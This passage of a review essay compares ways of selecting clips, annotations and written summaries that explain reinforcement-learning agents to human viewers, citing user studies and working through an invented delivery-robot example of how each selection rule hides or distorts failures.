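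High-scoring summaries led to better takeover decisions than low-scoring ones, but the car's flaw was simple. In the leftmost lane, it used a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. A classifier will predict this poorly unless the summary includes the leftmost lane, so the high-scoring summaries may have helped just by showing the car there. No group saw random clips or critical states, so the study doesn't show whether choosing summaries by score works better than using simpler rules.

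The test was also easier than supervising a car. Participants only chose between two paused scenes, so they couldn't intervene too often or too late, and they never had to weigh the benefits of an intervention against its downsides.

### When viewers ask for the clips themselves

A viewer may already have a particular worry, such as how a car behaves when it is boxed in. Amitai and colleagues built a search system that lets her ask for clips of that situation through drop-down menus. The system turns her choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

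Most people can learn to write these queries. In a usability study with 40 participants, about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the menu that restricts what happens in the middle of a clip.

The debugging study was much smaller, with 13 graduate students. Amitai and colleagues gave them a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another vehicle directly below it on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. The students first watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight then tested their guesses with queries, while the other five browsed 40 clips ranked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. If the two systems were equally good, a gap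 at least this large in favour of queries would arise by chance nearly a third of the time.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because students could at first earn 2 points by including the right trigger among several guesses but had to choose one guess at the end. Three of the five students in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with 2 points, and two of them dropped to 1.

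The students' comments are better evidence that queries help with this kind of task. To rule out a suspected trigger, they needed clips in which it was present but the car behaved normally. People with the search system could ask for these, while the others had to hope that one would appear. One of the others complained that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also tended to select moments close to a crash, and its clips sometimes started too late to include the trigger.

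But a query that specifies the outcome can mislead. One student searched for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, to see whether the car could get across without crashing. The system returns only clips that match the whole description, so every car in the results had reached lane 1. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do something should describe only the starting situation.

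*Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) is the only test of queries here from a separate research group. Viewers set up a state, such as a rescue robot beside a fire with a patient waiting elsewhere, and the program showed what the robot would do in that state. Because viewers weren't searching recordings, they could ask about states that the robot seldom or never visits.

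Each of the 24 participants studied three simulated robots, with a budget of 25 state-action pairs for each. For one robot, the machine-teaching method from the 2017 driving study by Huang and colleagues chose all the examples. For another, the participant chose them all. For the third, the participant could split the budget between their own queries and examples from Qian and Unhelkar's teaching program. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 new states.

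The mixed approach scored higher than fully automatic selection for all three robots. The largest gap was for a recycling robot (90% against 68%), but only eight people used each approach with that robot. Overall, the three approaches did not differ significantly in how well people predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or understood their goals (p = 0.22). The mixed approach also used a different teaching algorithm from the automatic one, so its higher scores may not be due to the queries.

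People who chose every example themselves did about as well as those who used the mixed approach. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that viewers may know better than a program what they haven't understood. This can only be true of gaps they are aware of, whereas an automatic rule might show them a situation they had never considered.

Viewers' own queries therefore seem most useful for checking a specific suspicion. Amitai and colleagues accept that a fixed summary may be better for forming a general impression, since writing queries takes effort. They recommend starting with HIGHLIGHTS and searching afterwards. In Qian and Unhelkar's study, three-quarters of participants wanted to see both kinds of example and choose the balance themselves. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar have since proposed a program that adapts the summary to each viewer.

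## Do annotations or written summaries add to the chosen rollouts?

Whether a program or the viewer picks the clips, the viewer still has to interpret them. A clip shows what the agent did but not why. Suppose a self-driving car moves into the right-hand lane. Its designers may have rewarded it for keeping right or for changing lanes, and the clip would look the same either way. The viewer also may not notice which of the many states in a HIGHLIGHTS clip made the program choose it.

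Agents that play alike can also rely on different information. In a survey for *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents whose play looked nearly identical. One of the agents depended on "hint pixels" in the image, but 67.7% of the students said it relied on the ball. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps marking what had influenced the agent, and 67.7% named the hint pixels.

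### Saliency maps on top of the clips

In their 2021 Pac-Man study, Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps add anything to well-chosen clips. About half the participants saw the maps as green highlighting over the video. To make a map, the program starts from an action's Q-value and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the value among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share.

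Participants chose the better of two agents and also selected up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

| Clips shown | Saliency maps | Average object score | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
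| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps, which made almost no difference to people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. With random clips, the maps halved the object score. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), but a test for a decline on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.035. The maps may have misled people who saw uninformative clips, but the same people did slightly better at choosing between agents (p = 0.062), so neither result is conclusive.

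Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips wrote somewhat better descriptions with saliency maps than without (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agent attended to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings. Huber and colleagues conclude that saliency maps help people see what an agent attends to and that the clips help them see its goals.

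Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some complained that the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, people thought attention spread across the screen meant that the agent was considering more information, when it actually meant that the agent had not learned what was important. The maps also looked much the same for some actions, so they could not show why the agent chose one of these over another.

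Annotations can be hard to interpret even on still images. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's next move equally well from plain screenshots and from maps of the objects that influenced the agent. But the maps changed what people thought was important. In one scene, 60% of those who saw a map expected Pac-Man to continue down, while 75% of those who saw the screenshot expected him to go left, where there was a cherry.

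### Dividing the expected reward into parts

Reward decomposition addresses the "why" more directly. The designers split the reward into components, such as one for speed and one for keeping right, and the network learns a separate Q-value for each component *c*. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Suppose moving right has a value of 16 for each of two cars. For one car, 11 points come from being in the right-hand lane, 3 from changing lanes and 2 from speed. For the other, 3 come from being in the right-hand lane, 11 from changing lanes and 2 from speed. Clips of the two cars would look identical, but a bar chart of the components would show the difference.

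In two 2022 studies, Septon and colleagues combined these charts with HIGHLIGHTS and tested how well people could recognise an agent's priorities. They kept data from 127 people for the highway simulator and 159 for Pac-Man. In each study, some participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw randomly sampled states. Half of the groups watched video clips, and the other half saw a still image of each state with a bar chart below it. For each pair of goals, participants chose the one they thought the agent prioritised or answered that it was indifferent.

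| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Adding bar charts to random states | Better (p = 0.014) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Adding bar charts to HIGHLIGHTS states | Better (p = 0.018) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random states, without charts | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.002) |
| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random states, with charts | No significant difference | No significant difference |

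When people had the charts, the choice of states made little difference. Septon and colleagues think the selection may still help when an agent's preferences are close. One car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified this preference 55% of the time with charts of HIGHLIGHTS states and 44% with charts of random states, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. With video alone, they identified it 26% of the time from HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% from random clips, both below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets, no group scored above 31%.

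Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts suited this task unusually well, because the question was which reward mattered and the charts showed exactly that. The charts might be much less useful to a passenger who wants to know whether a car will cope with an icy bend. The groups with charts also studied still images while the others watched video, so part of the benefit could come from having more time to look.

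A tall bar can also mislead, because it shows how much reward the agent expects to collect, and that depends on what is available. A single pellet earns less than a power pill or a ghost, but the maze contains so many pellets that an agent trained with equal weights concentrates on them. Another practical limit is that a developer with a finished agent would have to retrain it or estimate the separate Q-values afterwards, whereas Septon and colleagues trained their agents with them from the start.

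People who saw the charts were more accurate than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but no more satisfied or confident, so they did not seem to notice how much the charts helped them.

### Turning many episodes into one description

Even with annotations, the viewer has to work out for herself what the examples have in common. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave this job to a language model. Their program works as follows:

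1. It runs the agent for 50 episodes in a small grid world, where the task might be to find a key and unlock a door.
2. A set of rules, called the captioner, turns every observation and action into words, such as "turn left". The program stores these captions with the reward so far.
3. The language model GPT-4 Turbo reads the captions, a description of the task and instructions to look for patterns. It writes ten candidate summaries.
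4. A second model turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists and keeps the candidate whose list is fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that candidates near the average were more general and those further away more specific.

A written summary can describe patterns that a viewer might not infer from a few clips. For example, the summary for an agent that could see only a small area around itself described a habit of following the right-hand wall.

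Some agents' episodes are too long for the language model to read at once. In a later version, *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) split the captions into parts, summarise each part and then summarise the summaries. They also add an agent that gathers resources and makes tools in Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft.

This method replaces the choice of a few clips with other choices that are harder for the reader to see, such as what the captions include. If a captioner for a self-driving car left out the colour of traffic lights, no summary of its captions could reveal that the car ignores red ones.

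### Checking for invented and missing patterns

A language model can also describe a pattern that isn't there. To check for this in 2025, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience training agents. Three of them watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, counting a partial match as half. The experts then judged whether the points that only the model had made were correct. By the same scoring, 82% of the model's points were correct.

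The second figure is unreliable as an error rate because an expert may accept a plausible claim about something she never noticed, or reject a true claim because the pattern didn't appear in her two minutes of video. All three experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls", which Admoni and colleagues list as possibly invented. No video could settle whether an agent "checks" for anything, because checking is an internal process.

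Developers can check some of a summary's claims against the recordings. According to one summary, an agent finished its episodes in 15 to 25 steps on average, which fits the measured average of 20.25. The summary's claim that the agent's rewards were near the maximum is more doubtful, because the agent averaged 0.73 and the most it could earn was just under 1.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the expert comparison can reveal a missing pattern only if an expert noticed it. The agent that averaged 20.25 steps failed in 7% of episodes, but none of the three insights that Admoni and colleagues print for it is about these failures. A flaw that appears in one episode in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of occurring in the 50 episodes the model reads. Even if it does, the program could discard the one candidate that mentions it. Summarising in stages adds another risk, because a failure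 that happens once in each part may look like an accident every time and be left out of the final summary.

### Readers preferred the text but did no better with it

Admoni and colleagues also compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's full episodes and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the written summaries higher on every scale, including clarity and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred them.

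In a second task, participants received either text or video summaries of three agents. For each summary, they chose which of three short videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Admoni and colleagues describe the text as equally good or better, but this result does not establish that, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference in either direction. For the agent that saw only a small area, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

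Participants' comments suggest why confidence may exceed accuracy. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly in the video and that the summary explained why. But the language model was given only captions and rewards, with no information about the agent's network, so any reason in its summary was a guess based on the agent's behaviour.

The 2026 paper repeats the figures of 192 participants and 75.5%, so it is not a second confirmation of the preference. In 2025, Admoni and colleagues suggested attaching clips to each pattern in the text. A reader could then see the evidence for a claim and would know what to look for in each clip. But someone would still have to choose the clips, and showing only cases that fit the description would make a false generalisation more convincing.

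### Summaries for teams of agents

When several agents work together, a clip of one of them can leave out the reason for what it does. A rescue robot beside a fallen beam may look stuck if the clip doesn't show that it needs a second robot to lift the beam. In a decentralised team, each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, so no single policy contains the team's plan.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises an episode by the order in which a team completes its tasks. For example, robot 1 might clear some rubble and then help lift a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps lift the same beam. The method lists each robot's tasks in order and merges the shared one. The resulting diagram has an arrow from the rubble to the beam and another from the fire to the beam. No arrow connects the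 rubble and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

For nine robots with seven tasks, these diagrams had 8 nodes, while the baseline, a separate graph for each robot, had 534 in total. This comparison exaggerates the diagrams' advantage, because each diagram covered one episode and the graphs covered 100. The 100 episodes also produced 100 different diagrams, so someone still had to decide which to show. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but that doesn't help when each occurs only once.

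In the user study, 20 people answered six questions with each method, such as which robots were most likely to do a task or whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). The graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence, but these sequences may not combine into the team's most likely plan.

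Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. This is nearly the opposite of the SySLLM result, where people strongly preferred the new summaries but did no better with them. Neither group watched video, so we don't know whether the diagrams help more than clips of the whole team. Participants also saw the diagrams as a table of tasks and a list of rules, which may have been easier to search than a graph.

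### Choosing transcripts of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing messages, commands or code, and its rollout is a transcript. It has no short list of actions with a Q-value for each, so a reviewer can't compute the range or the gap to the mean. She can compute entropy if she has access to the model's word probabilities, but it will be high whenever two wordings of the same command are equally likely. It might be better to sample the next step several times and count the different commands that result. Random selection needs no values, and selecting for diversity needs only a distance between transcripts. Ranking by final reward is also possible, but it is of little use for tasks that an agent either passes or fails, because if 70 of 100 runs succeed, the best run and the median run have the same reward.

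If the environment can return to a saved point, a reviewer can also replace one step and compare the outcomes, as in the tests of true criticality. The replacement has to be plausible, since random text would usually do nothing. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) similarly compares two actions from the same state to help a language model learn rules from an agent's experience. These rules were only 0.31 percentage points better than those learned from full retries, and worse than a fixed prompt. In another test, learning from step-by-step records worked 3.75 points better than learning from compact summaries, which suggests that summaries can lose useful detail.

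*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) tests selection by reward. A language model read a policy's best, worst and median rollouts, then revised the policy. When the rollouts conflicted, the model gave too much weight to vivid failures, so the final method shows it only the median rollout, along with the average, the extremes and the number of successes and failures. The readers in both papers were language models, but people may make a similar mistake, as viewers in the highway pilot did after seeing collisions. *ReTrace* (2025) involves human readers, but it compares ways of displaying a model's reasoning, not ways of choosing transcripts.

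## What does each selection rule show and hide about the same agent?

Researchers have mostly tested selection rules on different agents and with different questions, which makes the rules hard to compare. Applying them all to one agent makes it easier to tell how much the rule affects what people see. The agent below and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the exit of a building with four rooms, A to D. In training, it always started in A. The developer records 100 ordinary runs. In room A, the robot passes a pit 100 times. In room B, it goes through a junction 45 times and stops at a charger 5 times. It never enters C or D, so the developer steers it into each of those rooms, as Frost and colleagues did in their four-room grid, and lets it continue on its own.

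There are now six candidate segments, and the viewer has time to watch two. Importance is the range of the robot's Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS.

| Room | What the segment shows | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot goes one step out of its way to avoid a pit | 9 |
| A | It avoids the same pit in almost the same way | 8 |
| B | It takes one of two equally good corridors at a junction | 1 |
| B | It leaves its route to recharge | 4 |
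| C | It circles until time runs out | 0.5 |
| D | It reaches the exit | 2 |

### Two clips chosen by importance

If the developer ranks the segments by importance alone, the viewer sees the robot avoid the pit twice. This shows her that the robot can get past the pit, but she may wrongly conclude that it copes with danger in general. She learns nothing about the other three rooms.

A larger budget doesn't help much. The failure in C has the lowest importance, so she would see it only if she watched all six candidates. In the full recording, if all 100 pit passages score above 4, she would have to watch every one of them before she got to the charger.

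Taking the most important segment from each room the robot visits gives one clip of it passing the pit and one of it stopping at the charger. Clustering the recorded states would give the same pair if the clusters matched the rooms. The viewer now knows that the robot avoids the pit and recharges when it needs to. She may wrongly think it does both about equally often, when it passes the pit 20 times for every stop at the charger. Both clips show good decisions, so she still has no reason to expect a failure.

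Adding the clips from C and D to the pool doesn't change this. If the developer ranks all six segments by importance but skips near-duplicates, the order is the pit, the charger, D, the junction and C. The developer has already recorded the robot's worst behaviour, the failure in C, but the selection rule leaves it out unless the budget is at least five.

### Two clips chosen at random

The robot's 100 ordinary runs contain 150 moments at the pit, the junction or the charger, and two-thirds of these are at the pit. Two random clips therefore both show the pit about 44% of the time. One shows the pit and the other the junction 40% of the time, and at least one shows the charger less than 7% of the time.

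The most likely random summary is therefore two clips of the robot passing the pit, much like the summary chosen by importance. But a viewer who knows how the developer chose the clips can draw a different conclusion from it. Two random clips of the pit are some evidence that the robot passes it often, while two chosen by importance are not, because the robot might have come near the pit only twice in 100 runs.

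Random clips could also make her think that the robot never needs to recharge. And they are representative only of the runs they come from. If the robot will sometimes start in C when people use it, random clips from training won't be representative of the situations it will face.

### Starting in a random room

Now suppose each clip begins in a room drawn at random, with all four rooms equally likely. The chance that at least one of two clips starts in C is

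1 − (3/4)² = 7/16,

or about 44%. With ten clips it is about 94%. Of the rules so far, this is the only one with a reasonable chance of showing the failure, but with a budget of two the viewer will still miss it more often than not. The developer can improve the odds by never drawing the same room twice. Two clips then include C half the time, and four clips always do.

A viewer who sees the clips from C and D can correctly conclude that the robot handles one unfamiliar room and not the other, but she may also think it fails half the time. If she happens to see A and D instead, she may think it works everywhere.

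One clip per room also shows little about how reliable the robot is there. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent would always act the same way in the same situation. If the robot reached the exit from D on only six tries out of ten, a single clip would still show a success 60% of the time. Ten clips with random start rooms include only two or three from D on average, which is too few to measure the robot's success rate there.

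### Comparing the robot with its older version

Suppose an older version of the robot drives past the charger and runs out of power, but otherwise behaves exactly the same. DISAGREEMENTS, the algorithm that looks for states where two agents act differently, would use the whole budget on the charger and show what each version does there.

These two clips are the best ones to show someone deciding whether to install the update. She can rightly conclude that the new version is better at the charger, but she may also wrongly conclude that the versions often behave differently or that the new one has no serious faults. Both versions circle in C, and a comparison can't reveal a fault they share.

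The simulated runs also have to include a stop at the charger, which the robot makes in one run out of 20. With ten runs led by each version, as in Amitai and Amir's highway study, there is about a 64% chance that at least one run includes a stop. If none does, the program finds no disagreements, and the developer may think the update changed nothing.

Saulières found only two methods for comparing policies. DISAGREEMENTS searches for differences in performance, and the other searches for differences in preferences. The second would suit a case where the older robot skipped the charger because its designers had rewarded it more for speed.

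### Choosing clips for what a viewer would infer

A machine-teaching program would choose clips according to how the viewer learns. If she infers the robot's rewards from its behavior, she can learn from the pit clip that the robot prefers an extra step to the risk of falling in, and from the charger clip that it values its battery more than a short route. She would learn almost nothing from the junction clip, because the corridors are equally good and nearly any reward would fit either choice. The program would therefore probably pick the pit and charger clips.

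From these clips, she would predict that the robot heads sensibly for the exit in every room, but in room C it circles until time runs out. The program selects clips that teach the reward, and circling doesn't fit that reward, so the selection rule gives no reason to show it to her.

The result could be different for a viewer who predicts actions by recalling similar situations. If the developer scores summaries by the viewer's predictions in unseen states, as Lage and colleagues did, and counts all four rooms equally, a program would probably include C, because without that clip the viewer would get most of a room wrong. But the program needs data on what the robot does in C, so somebody must have run the robot there first.

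### Two reasons for low importance

The junction has an importance of 1 and room C has 0.5, so a critical-state method treats them as almost equally unimportant. At the junction, the choice of corridor doesn't matter. The robot might value one corridor at 60 and the other at 59, and it is right that both lead to the exit.

A lot is at stake in C, but the robot's Q-values don't reflect that. The robot has never been there, so the values are guesses. They might all lie between 60 and 60.5, although the robot will earn nothing whichever action it takes next. A better robot would leave by the door and reach the exit.

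Ranking states by low expected reward wouldn't find this failure either, because the robot's reward estimate is as high in C as at the junction. The Amidar agent that Witty and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake.

In a small building, the developer can tell the two cases apart by counting visits. The robot has been through the junction many times and has never entered C, so low importance is more believable at the junction than in C. Counting doesn't work in a large environment, where an agent may never see the same state twice. Sequeira and Gervasio suggested in 2020 that a model of how familiar a situation is could replace the count.

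The toolkit in *IxDRL* (2023) includes a measure of this kind. It calculates how much several models differ in their predictions of what will happen next. The models should mostly agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The study did not test whether the measure helps people understand an agent.

An agent can be familiar with a state without being competent in it. For example, a robot could spend thousands of training runs circling in a room without ever finding the door, so the room would be familiar but still have low importance.

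The most direct check is to look at how each recorded run ended. Of the six candidates, only the clip from C ends in failure, so sorting by outcome would put it first. Sorting this way doesn't use Q-values, but it requires a run that starts in C and a clear definition of failure.

### Why selected clips distort frequencies

Suppose that when people use the robot, 90% of its runs start in A, 5% in B, 4% in D and 1% in C. Suppose also that it always fails from C and never fails from anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is then

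0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%.

If the developer gives each room an equal chance, on average a quarter of the clips will show a failure. A viewer who treats the clips as a fair sample will think the robot fails 25 times as often as it does.

Selecting by importance also distorts frequencies. When the summary has one clip from each visited room, the charger takes up half of the summary but only one in 30 of the recorded moments.

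News coverage has a similar effect. In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell discuss why people tend to rate murder as more common than suicide. Newspapers report more murders, so even a reader who remembers the reports perfectly and reasons correctly from them could make this mistake. Likewise, someone who watches selected clips closely and remembers them all can still misjudge how often the agent fails.

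She could correct for this if she knew how the clips were selected and how common each room is in use. But *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) argues that people are generally bad at such corrections, so the bias in a sample carries over to their judgments.

Matching the real frequencies would probably hide the failure, because ten clips drawn from runs with realistic starts would have only about a 10% chance of including C. The clips in a short summary can show a rare failure or accurately convey how rare it is, but they can't reliably do both on their own.

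### Labels and a separate random sample

One remedy is to label each clip with how common its situation is. The label on the clip from C might be "About 1 start in 100. The robot failed in 20 of 20 test runs from this room." The viewer can use the first number to correct her impression of how often the problem arises, and the second to see that the clip wasn't a freak result. She still has to judge how much a failure matters, since at 1,000 deliveries a day, a 1% failure rate means about ten failures daily.

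If the developer doesn't know how often the robot will start in C, the label should list the frequency as unknown. The developer can't estimate it from the robot's training runs, because none of them started in C.

In 2018, Amir and Amir called for summaries to convey how likely each state is. They had noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent by pointing to a single event, and they worried that people would give such events too much or too little weight. No published user study seems to test whether likelihood labels prevent this.

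Some related methods display probabilities. Saulières describes a policy graph that groups similar states and marks each arrow between groups with the probability of that transition. A viewer can see what usually happens next, but not directly how often the agent gets into each situation. Sequeira and Gervasio proposed adding figures on an agent's overall performance and short descriptions of what the clips show, but left both for future work.

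Labels may not be enough. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, a psychology study of group judgments, found that people adopt the arguments they hear most often, even after explicit reminders not to be misled by repetition. A label with a specific number may work better than a general warning, but a developer should still check what viewers believe about the failure rate rather than assume they have used the label.

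The developer should also explain in the label how the clips were chosen. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to sports scouting videos, which they note often show only a player's successes. HIGHLIGHTS, however, is meant to show important moments whether or not they go well. A viewer who thinks she is watching the agent's best moments will draw the wrong conclusion from a clip of a narrow escape.

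The other remedy is to show a random sample alongside the selected clips and keep the two sets separate. The viewer could watch five random runs to learn what the robot usually does, then the clips from C and the charger to learn what else it can do. The random runs should start where the robot will start when deployed, or they will only show how it behaved in training.

Five random clips are too few to measure a rare failure. Fiedler and colleagues describe a standard rule for small samples, which assumes that every possible failure rate is equally likely at first. Under this rule, a viewer who sees five runs without a failure should estimate the failure rate at (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. The robot's true rate is 1%, so besides the clips, she needs a failure rate measured over many more runs.

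The Frogger study came closest to testing such a mixture, and its combination of frequent and infrequent clips did fairly well. Participants weren't told which clips showed common situations, so it's unclear whether labels would have helped them further.

### Which rule suits which question?

No study has compared all the rules in the table below, so the last column is a judgement based on what each rule selects.

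| Rule | What it needs | What it reveals | What it can miss | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random segments | Recordings | What the agent usually does | Rare events and places the agent did not go | What does it do most of the time? |
| Importance alone | Q-values or action probabilities | Moments when the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimate | Variety, dangers the agent doesn't recognise and states where it always fails | How does it act when it sees a lot at stake? |
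| Importance with diversity | The same, plus a way to tell situations apart | Several kinds of important moment | The same dangers and failures, and how common each situation is | Which of two agents is more skilled? |
| Frequent and infrequent states | Visit counts or a measure of familiarity | Routine behaviour and some weak points | States the agent never visits | What is it good at, and where does it need help? |
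| Evenly spread start states | A simulator or another way to move the agent | Successes and failures in unfamiliar situations | How common those situations are, and small regions of failure | Will it succeed somewhere new, and where might I have to take over? |
| Search for a chosen behaviour | A simulator, a measure of the behaviour and an estimate of how common each scenario is | Likely situations that produce the behaviour | Problems nobody thought to search for | When does it do this? |
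| Machine teaching | A model of how the viewer learns, and often the true reward | The agent's goals or habits | Mistakes that don't fit the reward | What will it do next? |
| Disagreement between agents | Both policies and a simulator that can return to a saved moment | Situations where the agents act differently, and what follows | Faults the agents share | Which version should I use? |
| The viewer's own queries | Searchable recordings or a simulator | Evidence for or against a suspicion | Problems the viewer does not suspect | Am I right about what causes this fault? |
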